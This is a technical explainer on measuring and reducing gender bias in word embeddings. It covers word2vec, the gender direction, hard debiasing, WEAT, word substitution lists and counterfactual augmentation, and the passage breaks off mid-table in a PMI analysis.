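# Replacing gendered words before training word embeddings, and the gender signals that remain

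## Word embeddings, the gender direction and how bias is measured

A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word. Programs learn these vectors from large collections of text, and words used in similar ways end up with similar vectors. Search engines and recruitment software can use them to match texts that have similar meanings but share few exact words. The vectors also pick up associations from the text, including gender stereotypes. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues found in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) that, in embeddings learned from Google News articles, "nurse" and "librarian" lie closer to "she", while "architect" and "philosopher" lie closer to "he".

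Word substitution is one of the simplest remedies for gender bias in word embeddings. An engineer replaces gendered words such as "she", "he", "woman" and "man" with neutral ones such as "they" and "person", then trains the embeddings on the altered text. Researchers often use it as a baseline for more elaborate methods. How well it works depends on what else in the text carries gender, and finding that out takes some knowledge of how the vectors are learned and where they encode gender.

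### How word2vec learns vectors

In the 1950s, linguists noticed that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate this in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* with the word "ongchoi". A reader who doesn't know the word, but sees it in sentences about sauteing it with garlic and serving it over rice, will guess that it is a leafy green, because "spinach" and "chard" appear in similar sentences.

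Word2vec, a method developed by Google researchers, turns this observation into a prediction exercise. A window slides along the text, covering one middle word and a few words on either side. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) proposed two versions. The continuous bag-of-words version (CBOW) averages the vectors of the surrounding words and predicts the middle word from that average. It worked best with four words on either side. The skip-gram version predicts each surrounding word from the middle one. In the paper's experiments, it predicted words up to ten positions away, but sampled distant words less often because they are usually less related to the middle word.

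Skip-gram gives every word $w$ two vectors, $v_w$ for its appearances in the middle of the window and $u_w$ for its appearances as a neighbour. The probability of finding neighbour $c$ near $w$ is

$$p(c\mid w)=\frac{\exp(u_c\cdot v_w)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(u_{c'}\cdot v_w)}$$

where the dot product $u_c\cdot v_w$ multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The sum at the bottom runs over the entire vocabulary, often between 100,000 and ten million words, which makes it far too slow to compute at every step. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, replaced it with negative sampling. For each real neighbour the program draws $k$ random "noise" words $n_1,\dots,n_k$ and learns to tell the real one from the noise, by making this quantity as large as possible:

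$$\log\sigma(u_c\cdot v_w)+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\sigma(-u_{n_i}\cdot v_w),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Jurafsky and Martin use the example "a tablespoon of apricot jam, a pinch", where "apricot" is the target word and the two words on each side are its context. All vectors start out random. One training step moves the vectors of "apricot" and "jam" a little closer together and moves "apricot" away from noise words such as "Tolstoy". Over a large text, training pulls two words that share many neighbours towards the same places, so they end up near each other even if they never appear in the same sentence.

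Word2vec is old for the field, but its principle has lasted. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) treats CBOW as a special case of the training behind BERT, a 2018 language model that learns by filling in hidden words. CBOW hides a single word and uses a plain average instead of BERT's large network.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

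$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). Jurafsky and Martin count how often "pie", "data" and "computer" occur near each word in Wikipedia, and get a cosine of 0.996 between "digital" and "information" but only 0.018 between "cherry" and "information". Differences between vectors also carry meaning. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a point whose nearest word is "queen", which suggests that gender might correspond to a direction.

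A resume has hundreds of words, but most software takes one vector for the whole text. An easy way to get this document vector is to average the vectors of the words. Rus, Luppes and colleagues (2022), in *Closing the Gender Wage Gap*, trained word2vec on 12 million Dutch job vacancies and represented each of 904,576 resumes as the mean of its words' 300-number vectors. The average ignores word order, and any single word has little effect on it.

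### The gender direction and direct bias

Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives an arrow that points roughly from male to female. The arrow varies from pair to pair because the paired words differ in more than gender. "Man" is also an exclamation and a verb, and "grandfather" is used as a verb, as in grandfathering a regulation, but "grandmother" is not. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined ten pairs, including she–he, woman–man, daughter–son and Mary–John. They computed the ten differences and took their first principal component, the single direction that accounts for the most variation among them. It explained far more than any other component. This unit vector, $g$, is the gender direction.

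With every word vector scaled to length 1, the gender bias of a word $w$ is its projection on the gender direction, $w\cdot g$, where positive values mean female. "Mother" should score high and a neutral word such as "shoes" should score near zero. It is a problem if "receptionist" also scores high. Many later papers use the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she" instead of the ten-pair direction. Projections on she–he agree moderately with human opinion, with a rank correlation of 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypically female or male each occupation was.

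When a document vector is the average of its word vectors, its gender score is the average of the words' scores, because projection is linear (this is before any rescaling of the document vector's length). As an invented example, suppose a 300-word resume contains one strongly gendered word with a projection of 0.6 and a hundred job-related words that lean the same way by only 0.05 each. The gendered word adds 0.002 to the resume's score, while the job-related words together add about 0.017, more than eight times as much.

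Direct bias means that a neutral word lies closer to the gendered words of one gender than to those of the other, as "nurse" lies closer to "she" than to "he". For a whole set $N$ of neutral words, Bolukbasi and colleagues define

$$\text{DirectBias}_c=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w\in N}\lvert\cos(w,g)\rvert^{c}$$

where $c$ sets the strictness: at $c=1$ every word counts in proportion to its lean, and at $c=0$ any lean at all counts in full. For 327 occupation words they got 0.08 at $c=1$. That looks tiny, but in 300 dimensions almost any two directions are nearly at right angles. A direction picked at random would have an average absolute cosine of about 0.046 with $g$. So the occupations lean towards one gender or the other clearly more than chance would suggest, though word vectors are not spread evenly over all directions and the comparison is only rough.

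### Hard debiasing

Hard debiasing, the remedy that Bolukbasi and colleagues built on the gender direction, edits the vectors after training. Its first step, neutralising, subtracts the gender component from every word that ought to be neutral and stretches what remains back to length 1:

$$w_{\text{new}}=\frac{w-(w\cdot g)\,g}{\lVert w-(w\cdot g)\,g\rVert}$$

The second step, equalising, deals with gendered pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". If $\mu$ is the average of the two vectors and $\nu=\mu-(\mu\cdot g)\,g$ is that average without its gender component, the new vectors are

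$$\nu+\sqrt{1-\lVert\nu\rVert^2}\;g\quad\text{and}\quad \nu-\sqrt{1-\lVert\nu\rVert^2}\;g$$

The pair now differs in gender only, by the same amount on each side.

A made-up example in two dimensions shows why both steps are necessary. Let the first coordinate be gender, so $g=(1,0)$, and let "nurse" be $(0.6,\,0.8)$, "grandmother" $(0.8,\,0.6)$ and "grandfather" $(-0.6,\,0.8)$. Neutralising subtracts $0.6\,g$ from "nurse", which leaves $(0,\,0.8)$, and rescaling gives $(0,\,1)$. For the grandparent pair, $\mu=(0.1,\,0.7)$ and $\nu=(0,\,0.7)$, so equalising moves the two words to about $(0.71,\,0.7)$ and $(-0.71,\,0.7)$.

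| Stage | cos(nurse, grandmother) | cos(nurse, grandfather) |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| After neutralising | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| After equalising | 0.70 | 0.70 |

After the first step alone, "nurse" is closer to "grandfather" than to "grandmother", because those two words also differ in directions other than gender. Equalising removes that difference. The example overstates how much of a word's vector is removed, because it has only two dimensions. A neutral word in a 300-dimensional embedding keeps 299 of them.

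Hard debiasing worked well on the tests used in 2016. Bolukbasi and colleagues had the program generate 150 analogies of the form "he is to x as she is to y", and crowd workers judged 19% of them stereotypical before debiasing and 6% after. The completion of "he is to doctor as she is to" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on three standard tests of embedding quality changed by at most 0.4 points. The method requires someone to decide which words are gendered and may keep their gender. The team used dictionary definitions to pick 218 such words by hand from 26,377, then trained a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 words across the full vocabulary of three million.

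### Indirect bias

Gender can also shape the distances among neutral words. In the Google News embedding "receptionist" lies much closer to "softball" than to "football", and nothing about answering telephones explains it; both words have female associations. This is indirect bias: neutral words with the same gender stereotype lie close to one another. To estimate how much of a similarity comes from gender, Bolukbasi and colleagues compare it before and after removing the gender component. Writing $w_\perp$ for $w-(w\cdot g)\,g$,

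$$\beta(w,v)=\frac{1}{w\cdot v}\left(w\cdot v-\frac{w_\perp\cdot v_\perp}{\lVert w_\perp\rVert\,\lVert v_\perp\rVert}\right)$$

If two words have nothing in common except their gender component, $\beta$ is 1. It was 0.67 for "receptionist" and "softball", and −0.01 for "pitcher" and "softball". The second value is reassuring because pitchers play softball, so those two words are related for a reason other than gender.

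The measure counts only the component along $g$ as gender, so it counts any stereotype in the other 299 dimensions as ordinary similarity. This omission matters because stereotyped words stay grouped after hard debiasing, as Gonen and Goldberg found in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019).

Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine deleting every gendered word from a trained embedding, including "she", "he" and even "beard". "Receptionist" would still be closer to "softball" than to "football", because the deletion moves neither vector. Word substitution replaces gendered words before training, so it could change those distances.

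### The Word Embedding Association Test

Psychologists measure unspoken associations with the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into paired categories and go faster when a pairing fits an association they hold. In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted it to embeddings, with cosine similarity in place of reaction time. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) takes two equal-sized sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$, say mathematics words and arts words, and two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$, say male and female words. The association of one word is

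$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

and is positive when $w$ lies closer to $A$. The raw statistic adds these up over each target set and takes the difference:

$$S=\sum_{w\in X}s(w,A,B)-\sum_{w\in Y}s(w,A,B)$$

The effect size uses means, and divides by the standard deviation over all the target words together:

$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

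People sometimes report the raw statistic $S$ as if it were the effect size $d$, or the reverse, but the two can change differently. Suppose two mathematics words have associations of 0.10 and 0.06 with maleness, and two arts words have −0.04 and −0.08. Then $S=0.28$ and $d\approx1.92$. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an early draft of the work, gives the maximum of $d$ as 2.0. If a debiasing method halves all four associations, $S$ falls to 0.14 but $d$ stays at about 1.92, because the standard deviation also halves. $S$ depends on how strong the associations are and how many words are in the lists, while $d$ depends on how cleanly the two sets separate.

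Caliskan and colleagues tested vectors from GloVe, a method that learns embeddings from counts of co-occurring words, and found an effect size of 1.81 for male and female names with career and family words. The effect size was 1.06 for mathematics against arts and 1.24 for science against arts, with male and female terms as the attributes. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large, but they warn against reading these numbers that way because the "subjects" are words, not people. To test significance, they split the pooled target words into two equal halves in every possible way and count how often a split gives a larger $S$ than the real one. The scores are relative, so a high score for mathematics against arts could come from mathematics words leaning male, arts words leaning female, or both.

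### Gender classifiers and proxy signals

WEAT tests only the words on its lists, and a projection measures only one direction. A gender classifier requires fewer assumptions about where gender information lies in the vectors. The researcher trains a model on some of the vectors with known gender labels, then uses it to predict the labels of the rest. If the predictions are better than chance, the vectors still contain gender information. Failure is weaker evidence that the information is gone, since another kind of model, or the same one with more data, might have succeeded.

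A classifier's accuracy should be reported with the share of the larger class, because a classifier could reach that accuracy by always choosing that class. Gonen and Goldberg trained a classifier on 1,000 stereotyped words, half female and half male, and tested it on 4,000 others in the same proportion. On the original embedding it was right 98.25% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier that Bolukbasi and colleagues used to extend their list of gendered words was well over 99% accurate, but only 218 of the 26,377 words were gendered, so answering "neutral" every time would have scored 99.2%. Its F-score, which drops when a classifier misses gendered words or labels neutral ones as gendered, was a modest 0.627. In the study by Rus and colleagues, 52% of the resumes were from men, so the classifier's 86% accuracy was 34 points better than always answering "man".

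The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) avoids this problem. It is the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a classifier gives two women's resumes "female" scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three men's resumes 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The woman scores higher in five of the six woman–man pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Adding a second copy of each man's resume doubles both the total number of pairs and the number ranked correctly, so the AUC stays the same. For the resumes of Rus and colleagues, the AUC was 0.94.

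Those resumes were already anonymous, with no names, addresses or other contact details. The researchers had inferred each person's gender from a first name that the classifier never saw. The resumes still contained proxy signals, which are features that do not state gender but are correlated with it. Similarly, in research on discrimination, a rule discriminates directly if it uses gender itself and indirectly if it uses correlates of gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues took their terms "direct" and "indirect" from that research.

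A proxy for gender can be accurate about the world. Caliskan and colleagues compared how female the vectors of 50 occupation names were with the percentage of women in those jobs in the United States in 2015, and found a correlation of 0.90. In the data of Rus and colleagues, 102,798 men and 9,097 women had expressed interest in technology jobs, so guessing "man" for a job seeker in that group would be right 92% of the time. A job recommender has to use a person's interest in technology, but in this data that interest is also a strong indicator of gender.

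## Which words are replaced, and with what

Word substitution changes the training text and leaves the learning method alone. For software that compares resumes with vacancies, the procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a list of gendered words, with a replacement for each.
2. Split the text into tokens (words and punctuation marks) and look each one up in the list.
3. Replace every token that is on the list and keep all the others.
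4. Train a new embedding on the altered text, starting again from random vectors.
5. Make the same replacements in every resume and vacancy, and average the new vectors of its words.

If $r(w)$ is the replacement for word $w$ (or $w$ itself, if it isn't on the list) and $v'$ stands for the new vectors, a document with words $w_1,\dots,w_n$ gets the vector

$$d=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v'_{r(w_i)}$$

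In step 4, each sentence that used to move the vector for "nurse" towards "she" now moves it towards "they", and sentences about male engineers move "engineer" towards "they" as well. Because training starts from random vectors, the numbers in the new embedding have no fixed relation to those in the old one. A gender classifier trained on the old vectors does not work on the new ones, so a researcher comparing the two embeddings has to train a second classifier.

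### Neutral words, joint tokens and swapped copies

Take an invented passage: "She works as a nurse. Her manager, a kind man, praised her."

| Replacement | Result |
|---|---|
| Neutral words | They work as a nurse. Their manager, a kind person, praised them. |
| Joint tokens | he_she works as a nurse. his_her manager, a kind man_woman, praised his_her. |
| One gender (female) | She works as a nurse. Her manager, a kind woman, praised her. |
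| Added swapped copy | The original, plus: He works as a nurse. His manager, a kind woman, praised him. |

The joint tokens follow Hargrave, who in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Word Embeddings using Explicit Gender Free Corpus* merged 77 pairs of words in this way. Conversion to one gender is more common in translation. *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English* (2023) describes a system that offers the user an all-female, an all-male and an all-neutral version of a sentence. It produces the neutral version first, for a reason that the English pronouns make clear:

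| Use | Male | Female | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | he | she | they |
| Object | him | her | them |
| Before a noun | his | her | their |
| On its own | his | hers | theirs |
| Reflexive | himself | herself | themselves |

"Her" and "his" each appear in two rows, but the neutral form is different in every row. *GATE X-E* (2024) points out that anyone who knows the correct neutral pronoun can read off the male or female one. Going directly from "her" to a male pronoun requires some grammar to choose between "him" and "his".

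The replacements also change word counts differently. The table includes a variant from *It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) that swaps the genders in each document with a probability of one half, without adding a copy. Suppose the original text has $N$ words, and "he", "she" and "they" occur $h$, $s$ and $t$ times.

| Replacement | he | she | they | he_she | Text length |
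|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $h$ | $s$ | $t$ | 0 | $N$ |
| Neutral word | 0 | 0 | $h+s+t$ | 0 | $N$ |
| Joint token | 0 | 0 | $t$ | $h+s$ | $N$ |
| One gender (female) | 0 | $h+s$ | $t$ | 0 | $N$ |
| Added swapped copy | $h+s$ | $h+s$ | $2t$ | 0 | $2N$ |
| Random swap by document | about $(h+s)/2$ | about $(h+s)/2$ | $t$ | 0 | $N$ |

Word2vec ignores spelling, so replacing every "he" with "she" gives it the same training data as replacing both with he_she, apart from the token's name. The vector labelled "she" would then represent both men and women. Replacing both words with "they" has a different effect because "they" was already in the text, mostly referring to groups of people. Its new vector mixes those plural uses with all the former uses of "he" and "she".

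After neutral replacement, "he" and "she" have no vectors. Bartl and Leavy (2024), who trained word2vec on neutral text in *From Inclusive Language to Inclusive AI*, name this as a limitation. They accepted it because their bias measurements didn't depend on those two pronouns, and they suggest that future work could replace only a share of the pronouns, or only those that refer to people in general. The loss also complicates measurement, because the popular she–he direction no longer exists. Researchers have to use word pairs that the replacement list left unchanged, or carry over each word's gender lean from the old embedding. Hargrave recovered the two words by adding one extra number to the joint vector, positive for "he" and negative for "she".

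Adding a copy of the text with gendered words swapped keeps both pronouns in the training data. Suppose "nurse" occurs 90 times near "she" and 10 times near "he" in the original. In the doubled text, it occurs 100 times near each. The same is true of "engineer" if it originally occurs 10 times near "she" and 90 times near "he". But "he" still often occurs near "his", and "she" near "her", so the two pronouns' vectors should become more similar but not identical.

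### Counterfactual data augmentation

The swapped copy comes from Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), who in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* named it counterfactual data augmentation. They designed it for programs that learn from examples with known answers. If $D$ is a set of texts $x$ with answers $y$, and $c$ is the swap, the new training set is

$$D\cup\{(c(x),\,y):(x,y)\in D\}$$

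The answer stays the same when gendered words are replaced, so training does not teach the program that gender affects the answer. Word2vec trains without answers, so for an embedding the method only doubles the amount of text.

The naive form of the swap uses a list of 124 word pairs and exchanges the two words of each pair wherever they occur. A more careful form follows two grammatical rules. It turns "her" into "him" or "his" according to its part of speech, so that "her teacher was proud of her" becomes "his teacher was proud of him". It also leaves a gendered word alone if the word refers to someone with a proper name, because otherwise a passage about Queen Elizabeth would call her "he" and "king". The second rule requires coreference information, a record of which words in a text refer to the same person.

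Lu and colleagues tested the method on coreference programs and on a language model, which predicts the next word. For the coreference programs, they compared the scores for linking an occupation such as "doctor" with "he" and with "she" in otherwise identical sentences, and averaged the size of the gap over many occupations. In one program, the careful swap reduced the average gap from 3.00 to 1.03 with no loss of accuracy. In the language model, the careful swap reduced the gap by 46% and the naive swap reduced it by 85%. The name rule probably accounts for some of this difference, since it leaves many gendered words unswapped.

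Hall Maudslay and colleagues argue that the name rule can make bias worse. If a text describes Tom as a powerful executive and calls him "he", the copy repeats the sentence unchanged, so "he" occurs near "executive" twice as often. They instead propose swapping first names as well.

They also object to the doubling. In a doubled text, almost every word occurs an even number of times and hardly any word occurs just once, which is not true of natural text. Nobody knows exactly how this affects the vectors, but a program that discards words with fewer than ten occurrences, as theirs did, will keep words that occurred only five times in the original text. Swapping the words in randomly chosen documents avoids this, and swapping throughout each chosen document keeps a person from changing gender halfway through.

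The pairs cause other problems. Lu and colleagues' list includes manager–manageress, so every "manager" in the copy becomes a "manageress", although "manager" is now largely gender-neutral. The list pairs "masters" with "mistresses", so a "masters degree" on a resume would become a "mistresses degree". It also pairs "ladies" with "lords" and omits "gentlemen", so "ladies and gentlemen" becomes "lords and gentlemen". Some words have no single opposite. Hargrave had to choose one partner for "her" and took "his", leaving "him" off the list.

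Swapping can also produce nonsense even when every word pair is correct. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024), a survey, gives the example of a man who has hot flashes because of menopause. Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, add that dictionary-based swapping misses words outside the dictionary, and they trained a model to write the counterfactual text instead. Neutral replacement avoids the menopause problem, since "they have hot flashes because of menopause" is a reasonable sentence, but that sentence still reveals the person's likely gender.

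### A list with eleven rows

The baseline of Rus and colleagues used a much shorter list, with six rows for English and five for Dutch:

| Replacement | Female word | Male word |
|---|---|---|
| they | she | he |
| theirs | hers | his |
| themselves | herself | himself |
| person | woman | man |
| person | girl | boy |
| person | female | male |
| u (polite "you") | zij, ze (she) | hij (he) |
| uw (polite "your") | haar (her) | zijn (his) |
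| uzelf (yourself) | zijzelf (she herself) | hijzelf (he himself) |
| persoon (person) | vrouw (woman) | man (man) |
| persoon (person) | meisje (girl) | jongen (boy) |

Several errors are predictable from the list alone. Rus and colleagues didn't measure them, and their code may have avoided some.

The English list has no row for "him" or "her", although the paper's description of the method mentions "her". Taken literally, the list changes "his manager" to "theirs manager" and leaves "her manager" as it is. Because "hers" is a rare word, nearly every new "theirs" would replace a "his", and the supposedly neutral token would work as a male pronoun. This is a bigger problem than the bad grammar, which does word2vec little harm. The list also omits the plurals "men" and "women", as well as "mother", "husband" and "waitress".

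The Dutch rows matter more, because the vacancies are Dutch. "Zijn" means "his", but also "to be" and the plural "are". A typical vacancy might begin "Wij zijn op zoek naar een verpleegkundige" ("We are looking for a nurse"), which the list turns into the equivalent of "We your looking for a nurse". "Ze" can mean "they" as well as "she", so "ze zijn" ("they are") becomes "u uw" ("you your"). "Haar" also means "hair", so the list can replace that word in advertisements for hairdressers. The verb "zijn" is probably far more common in vacancies than the pronoun. If so, most replacements of "zijn" have nothing to do with gender, and the vector for "uw" reflects how a verb is used.

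The replacement list includes "man" twice because the word is the same in English and Dutch. If a program applied the English rows to Dutch text first, it would replace "man" with "person" but "vrouw" (woman) with "persoon". The text would then still use different words for men and women, though the difference would be less obvious.

Polite "you" is a strange substitute for "he", but Dutch had no well-established alternative. Van Boven, Du and Nguyen (2024) write in *Transforming Dutch* that the neutral pronouns "hen" and "die" were introduced in 2016, whereas English has had singular "they" for centuries. Molenaar reports that "hen" narrowly won a survey, and concludes that Dutch speakers had not widely adopted any neutral pronoun.

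A longer list would have a limited benefit. Few people call themselves "he" or "she" in a resume, so replacing pronouns changes few words there, and most of the effect must come through the vacancies used to train the embedding. The method changed little in Rus and colleagues' tests, and they suspected that the number or choice of their word pairs had limited it. They also called a complete list "challenging if not unfeasible", especially in several languages. Their result is therefore better evidence about this short list than about word substitution in general.

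### Using grammar to choose the pronoun

The NeuTral Rewriter (Vanmassenhove, Emmery and Shterionov, 2021), a tool for English, deals with many of these problems. Its rule-based version works in three stages. It first runs a tagger, which labels each word's part of speech, and a parser, which identifies how the words in a sentence depend on one another. It then replaces the pronouns. For "her", the part-of-speech label is enough to choose between "them" and "their". "His" has the same label in "his book" and "the book is his", so the rewriter needs the parser to choose between "their" and "theirs". Finally, a grammar checker corrects the verbs, changing "they works" to "they work".

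The rewriter can also replace nouns. "Policewoman" becomes "police officer", "freshman" becomes "first-year student" and "actress" becomes "actor". Even if "actor" isn't fully neutral in English, the replacement works for word2vec because it gives both sexes the same token. The lists leave out plain "man", "woman", "father" and "mother", so an embedding trained on the output still has a vector for each of these words. Researchers can use those vectors to compute a gender direction, but keeping the words also means that other words that appear near them in the text can acquire gender associations.

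Such tools are usually scored by word error rate, which is the number of word insertions, deletions and changes needed to correct the output, divided by the number of words in the correct version. On 500 sentences from Reddit, the unchanged text had an error rate of 11.02%. The rule-based rewriter reduced this to 0.52%, with 43 errors in total. Some came from the tagger, as when "He saw her run fast" became "They saw their run fast". Others came from the grammar checker, which treated "He's worked hard" as "He is worked hard" and produced "They are worked hard".

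A neural version, trained on more than two million sentences that the rule-based one had rewritten, made only 6 errors on the same test. Bartl and Leavy still used the rules to prepare 250 million tokens of web text, news and Wikipedia for word2vec, because the neural version often turned email addresses, digits and rare words into gibberish. Resumes contain many of these, so the rules are probably the right choice for them too.

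One example describes a fireman called Zachary who is opposed to commitments because of his parents' relationship. The rewriting changes "fireman" to "firefighter", "his parents" to "their parents", and "he" to "they", but it keeps the name Zachary.

### When adjectives and verbs carry gender

English marks gender mostly in pronouns and a limited set of nouns, but in Italian, "Tutti i senatori sono stati informati" ("All the senators have been informed") has masculine endings on almost every word. Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Gender-Neutral Rewriting in Italian* and neutralise it by rewriting the sentence as "Ogni membro del Senato ha ricevuto l'informazione" ("Every member of the Senate has received the information"). Italian can also reveal gender in the first person, since a man who hopes he has been clear writes "stato chiaro" and a woman writes "stata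 chiara". An Italian resume can therefore reveal its writer's gender many times without using a gendered pronoun or noun.

Swapping genders has the same difficulty because the program must find and change every word that agrees with the person. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) avoids this by swapping genders in English and machine-translating the result into the other language. Some Italian writers use a new ending for everyone, as in "lə professorə" for a professor of either sex, an example from *GFG -- Gender-Fair Generation* (2024). For word2vec, this would work much like he_she, but few training texts contain such forms, so a program would still have to find and change every ending.

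Another option in French is to use a collective noun, whose grammatical gender is fixed regardless of who belongs to the group. Doyen and Todirascu (2025), in *GeNRe*, compiled 315 such nouns and built a rewriter that uses them. It turns "les lecteurs assidus financent le journal" ("avid readers fund the newspaper") into "le lectorat assidu finance le journal" ("the avid readership funds the newspaper"). The article, adjective and verb have to change with the noun, so a parser and a set of rules find the words that depend on it, and another program reinflects them, correctly about 75% of the time. The rewriter's word error rate was about 4%, compared with 12.5% for unchanged text. Claude 3 Opus, a language model from 2024, did almost as well when the prompt supplied the right noun. Without the noun, its error rate was 12.3%, and it sometimes chose nouns that didn't fit, such as when it changed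 a king's debt to the merchants of Lübeck into a debt to "the business".

Most newer rewriting methods use language models. Piergentili and colleagues found that small models trained for the task could match or beat the best open model they tested, which was several times larger. They scored neutrality and preservation of meaning separately, because a rewriter can always make a sentence neutral by changing what it means. In their more detailed prompt, they told the models to leave proper names unchanged.

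*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) prompts a model to replace names as well as nouns and pronouns, and to neutralise stereotyped adjectives, so that "daring boy" becomes "adventurous child" and "emotional woman" becomes "sentimental person". A list of gendered words would miss "daring" and "emotional". But this method relies on the model to identify stereotyped adjectives and choose substitutes that are not stereotyped, and it isn't clear that "sentimental" is less associated with women than "emotional".

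Language models also tend to change more than they need to. In the neutral rewriting tests of *GATE X-E*, most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors were either unrelated changes or incorrect answers that the sentence needed no rewriting. *ProText* (2026) examines what models do with gender when they rewrite a text in another style. In one case, a customer's message about a present for "my husband" became a formal report about a gift for "their husband". The rewrite used a neutral pronoun, kept the gendered noun and added a good deal of new wording. Extra changes may not matter to a reader, but in an experiment on embeddings, each one makes it harder to tell whether the vectors changed because the gendered words were gone or because the model had rewritten the rest of the sentence. A fixed word list is crude but avoids this problem, because it changes only the words on it.

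## Why stereotyped words stay together when gendered words are gone

Substitution replaces only the words on a list, and "nurse" also occurs near hundreds of words that no such list contains. Whether "nurse" stays close to "caregiver" after substitution depends on how much of their closeness came from "she" and how much came from words like "ward" and "patient". The mathematics of word2vec makes it possible to separate the two contributions.

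### The table behind word2vec

In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), Levy and Goldberg proved that skip-gram with negative sampling approximately factorises a table of word associations. The table has a row for every word, a column for every context word (a word that occurs nearby), and a number in each cell for how strongly the two go together. The word vectors and the context vectors form two smaller tables whose product approximates the large one.

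Let $\#(w,c)$ be the number of times context $c$ occurs near word $w$, let $\#(w)$ and $\#(c)$ be the totals for each, and let $|D|$ be the number of all such pairs in the text. Levy and Goldberg collect every term of the training objective that involves one particular pair:

$$\ell(w,c)=\#(w,c)\,\log\sigma(x)+k\,\frac{\#(w)\,\#(c)}{|D|}\,\log\sigma(-x),\qquad x=u_c\cdot v_w$$

The first term comes from the pair's real occurrences in the text, the second from the times when the program draws $c$ as a noise word for $w$. Setting the derivative to zero, and using $\sigma(x)/\sigma(-x)=e^x$, gives the best value for the dot product:

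$$x=\log\frac{\#(w,c)\,|D|}{\#(w)\,\#(c)}-\log k$$

The first logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the pair. It is positive when the two words occur together more often than they would by chance, zero when they occur together exactly as often as they would by chance, and negative when they occur together less often.

The proof assumes that the vectors have enough dimensions for every dot product to reach its best value independently of the others, which real vectors don't have. On Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 189,533 words and $k=5$, the trained vectors missed the best possible value of the objective by 39% with 100 dimensions and by 7% with 1,000. The objective penalizes errors on frequent pairs more than errors on rare ones, so the vectors fit the frequent pairs better. According to *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada,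 Korchinski and colleagues, 2026), the compressed vectors keep the leading eigenvectors (roughly, the strongest overall patterns) of a table very close to the PMI table.

In this table, word substitution is a small operation. Replacing "she" and "he" with a single token adds their two columns together, and their two rows. Every other cell keeps its old value, because each replacement puts one token where another stood and so leaves $\#(w,c)$, $\#(w)$, $\#(c)$ and $|D|$ as they were. The association between "nurse" and "ward" is exactly what it was before. (In practice word2vec draws noise words by frequency raised to the power 3/4. Merging two columns then shifts all the other cells by the same small constant, which doesn't affect the argument.)

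Write $r$ for the ratio inside the logarithm. In the merged column, it is an average of the two old ratios, weighted by how common the two pronouns are:

$$r_{\text{merged}}=\frac{\#(\text{she})\,r_{\text{she}}+\#(\text{he})\,r_{\text{he}}}{\#(\text{she})+\#(\text{he})}$$

A word that occurs near "she" more often than chance and near "he" less often than chance ends up with a ratio close to 1, so the logarithm of that ratio is close to 0.

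### Four words and four contexts

Suppose that a small text yields these (invented) counts:

| Word | she | he | ward | engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 8 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| caregiver | 7 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| engineer | 2 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| mechanic | 1 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 18 | 22 | 20 | 20 |

Each row adds up to 20 and the whole table to 80. For "nurse" and "she", the ratio is $8\times80/(20\times18)\approx1.78$, and its natural logarithm is 0.58. A common simplification, positive PMI, sets all negative values to zero. Levy and Goldberg defend this by arguing that people easily think of what goes with a word ("Canada" and "snow") and rarely of what doesn't ("Canada" and "desert"). With $k=1$, the positive table also came within 0.0001% of the best possible value of the objective.

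| Word | she | he | she and he merged | ward | engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.58 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| caregiver | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.59 | 0 |
| engineer | 0 | 0.37 | 0 | 0 | 0.59 |
| mechanic | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |

Before substitution, each word's vector has columns for "she", "he", "ward" and "engine". Substitution replaces the "she" and "he" columns with a single merged column. Every word occurs 10 times near the merged pronoun, which is the number expected by chance ($10\times80/(20\times40)=1$), so the merged column is zero for every word and does not distinguish between them.

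| Pair | Cosine before | Cosine after |
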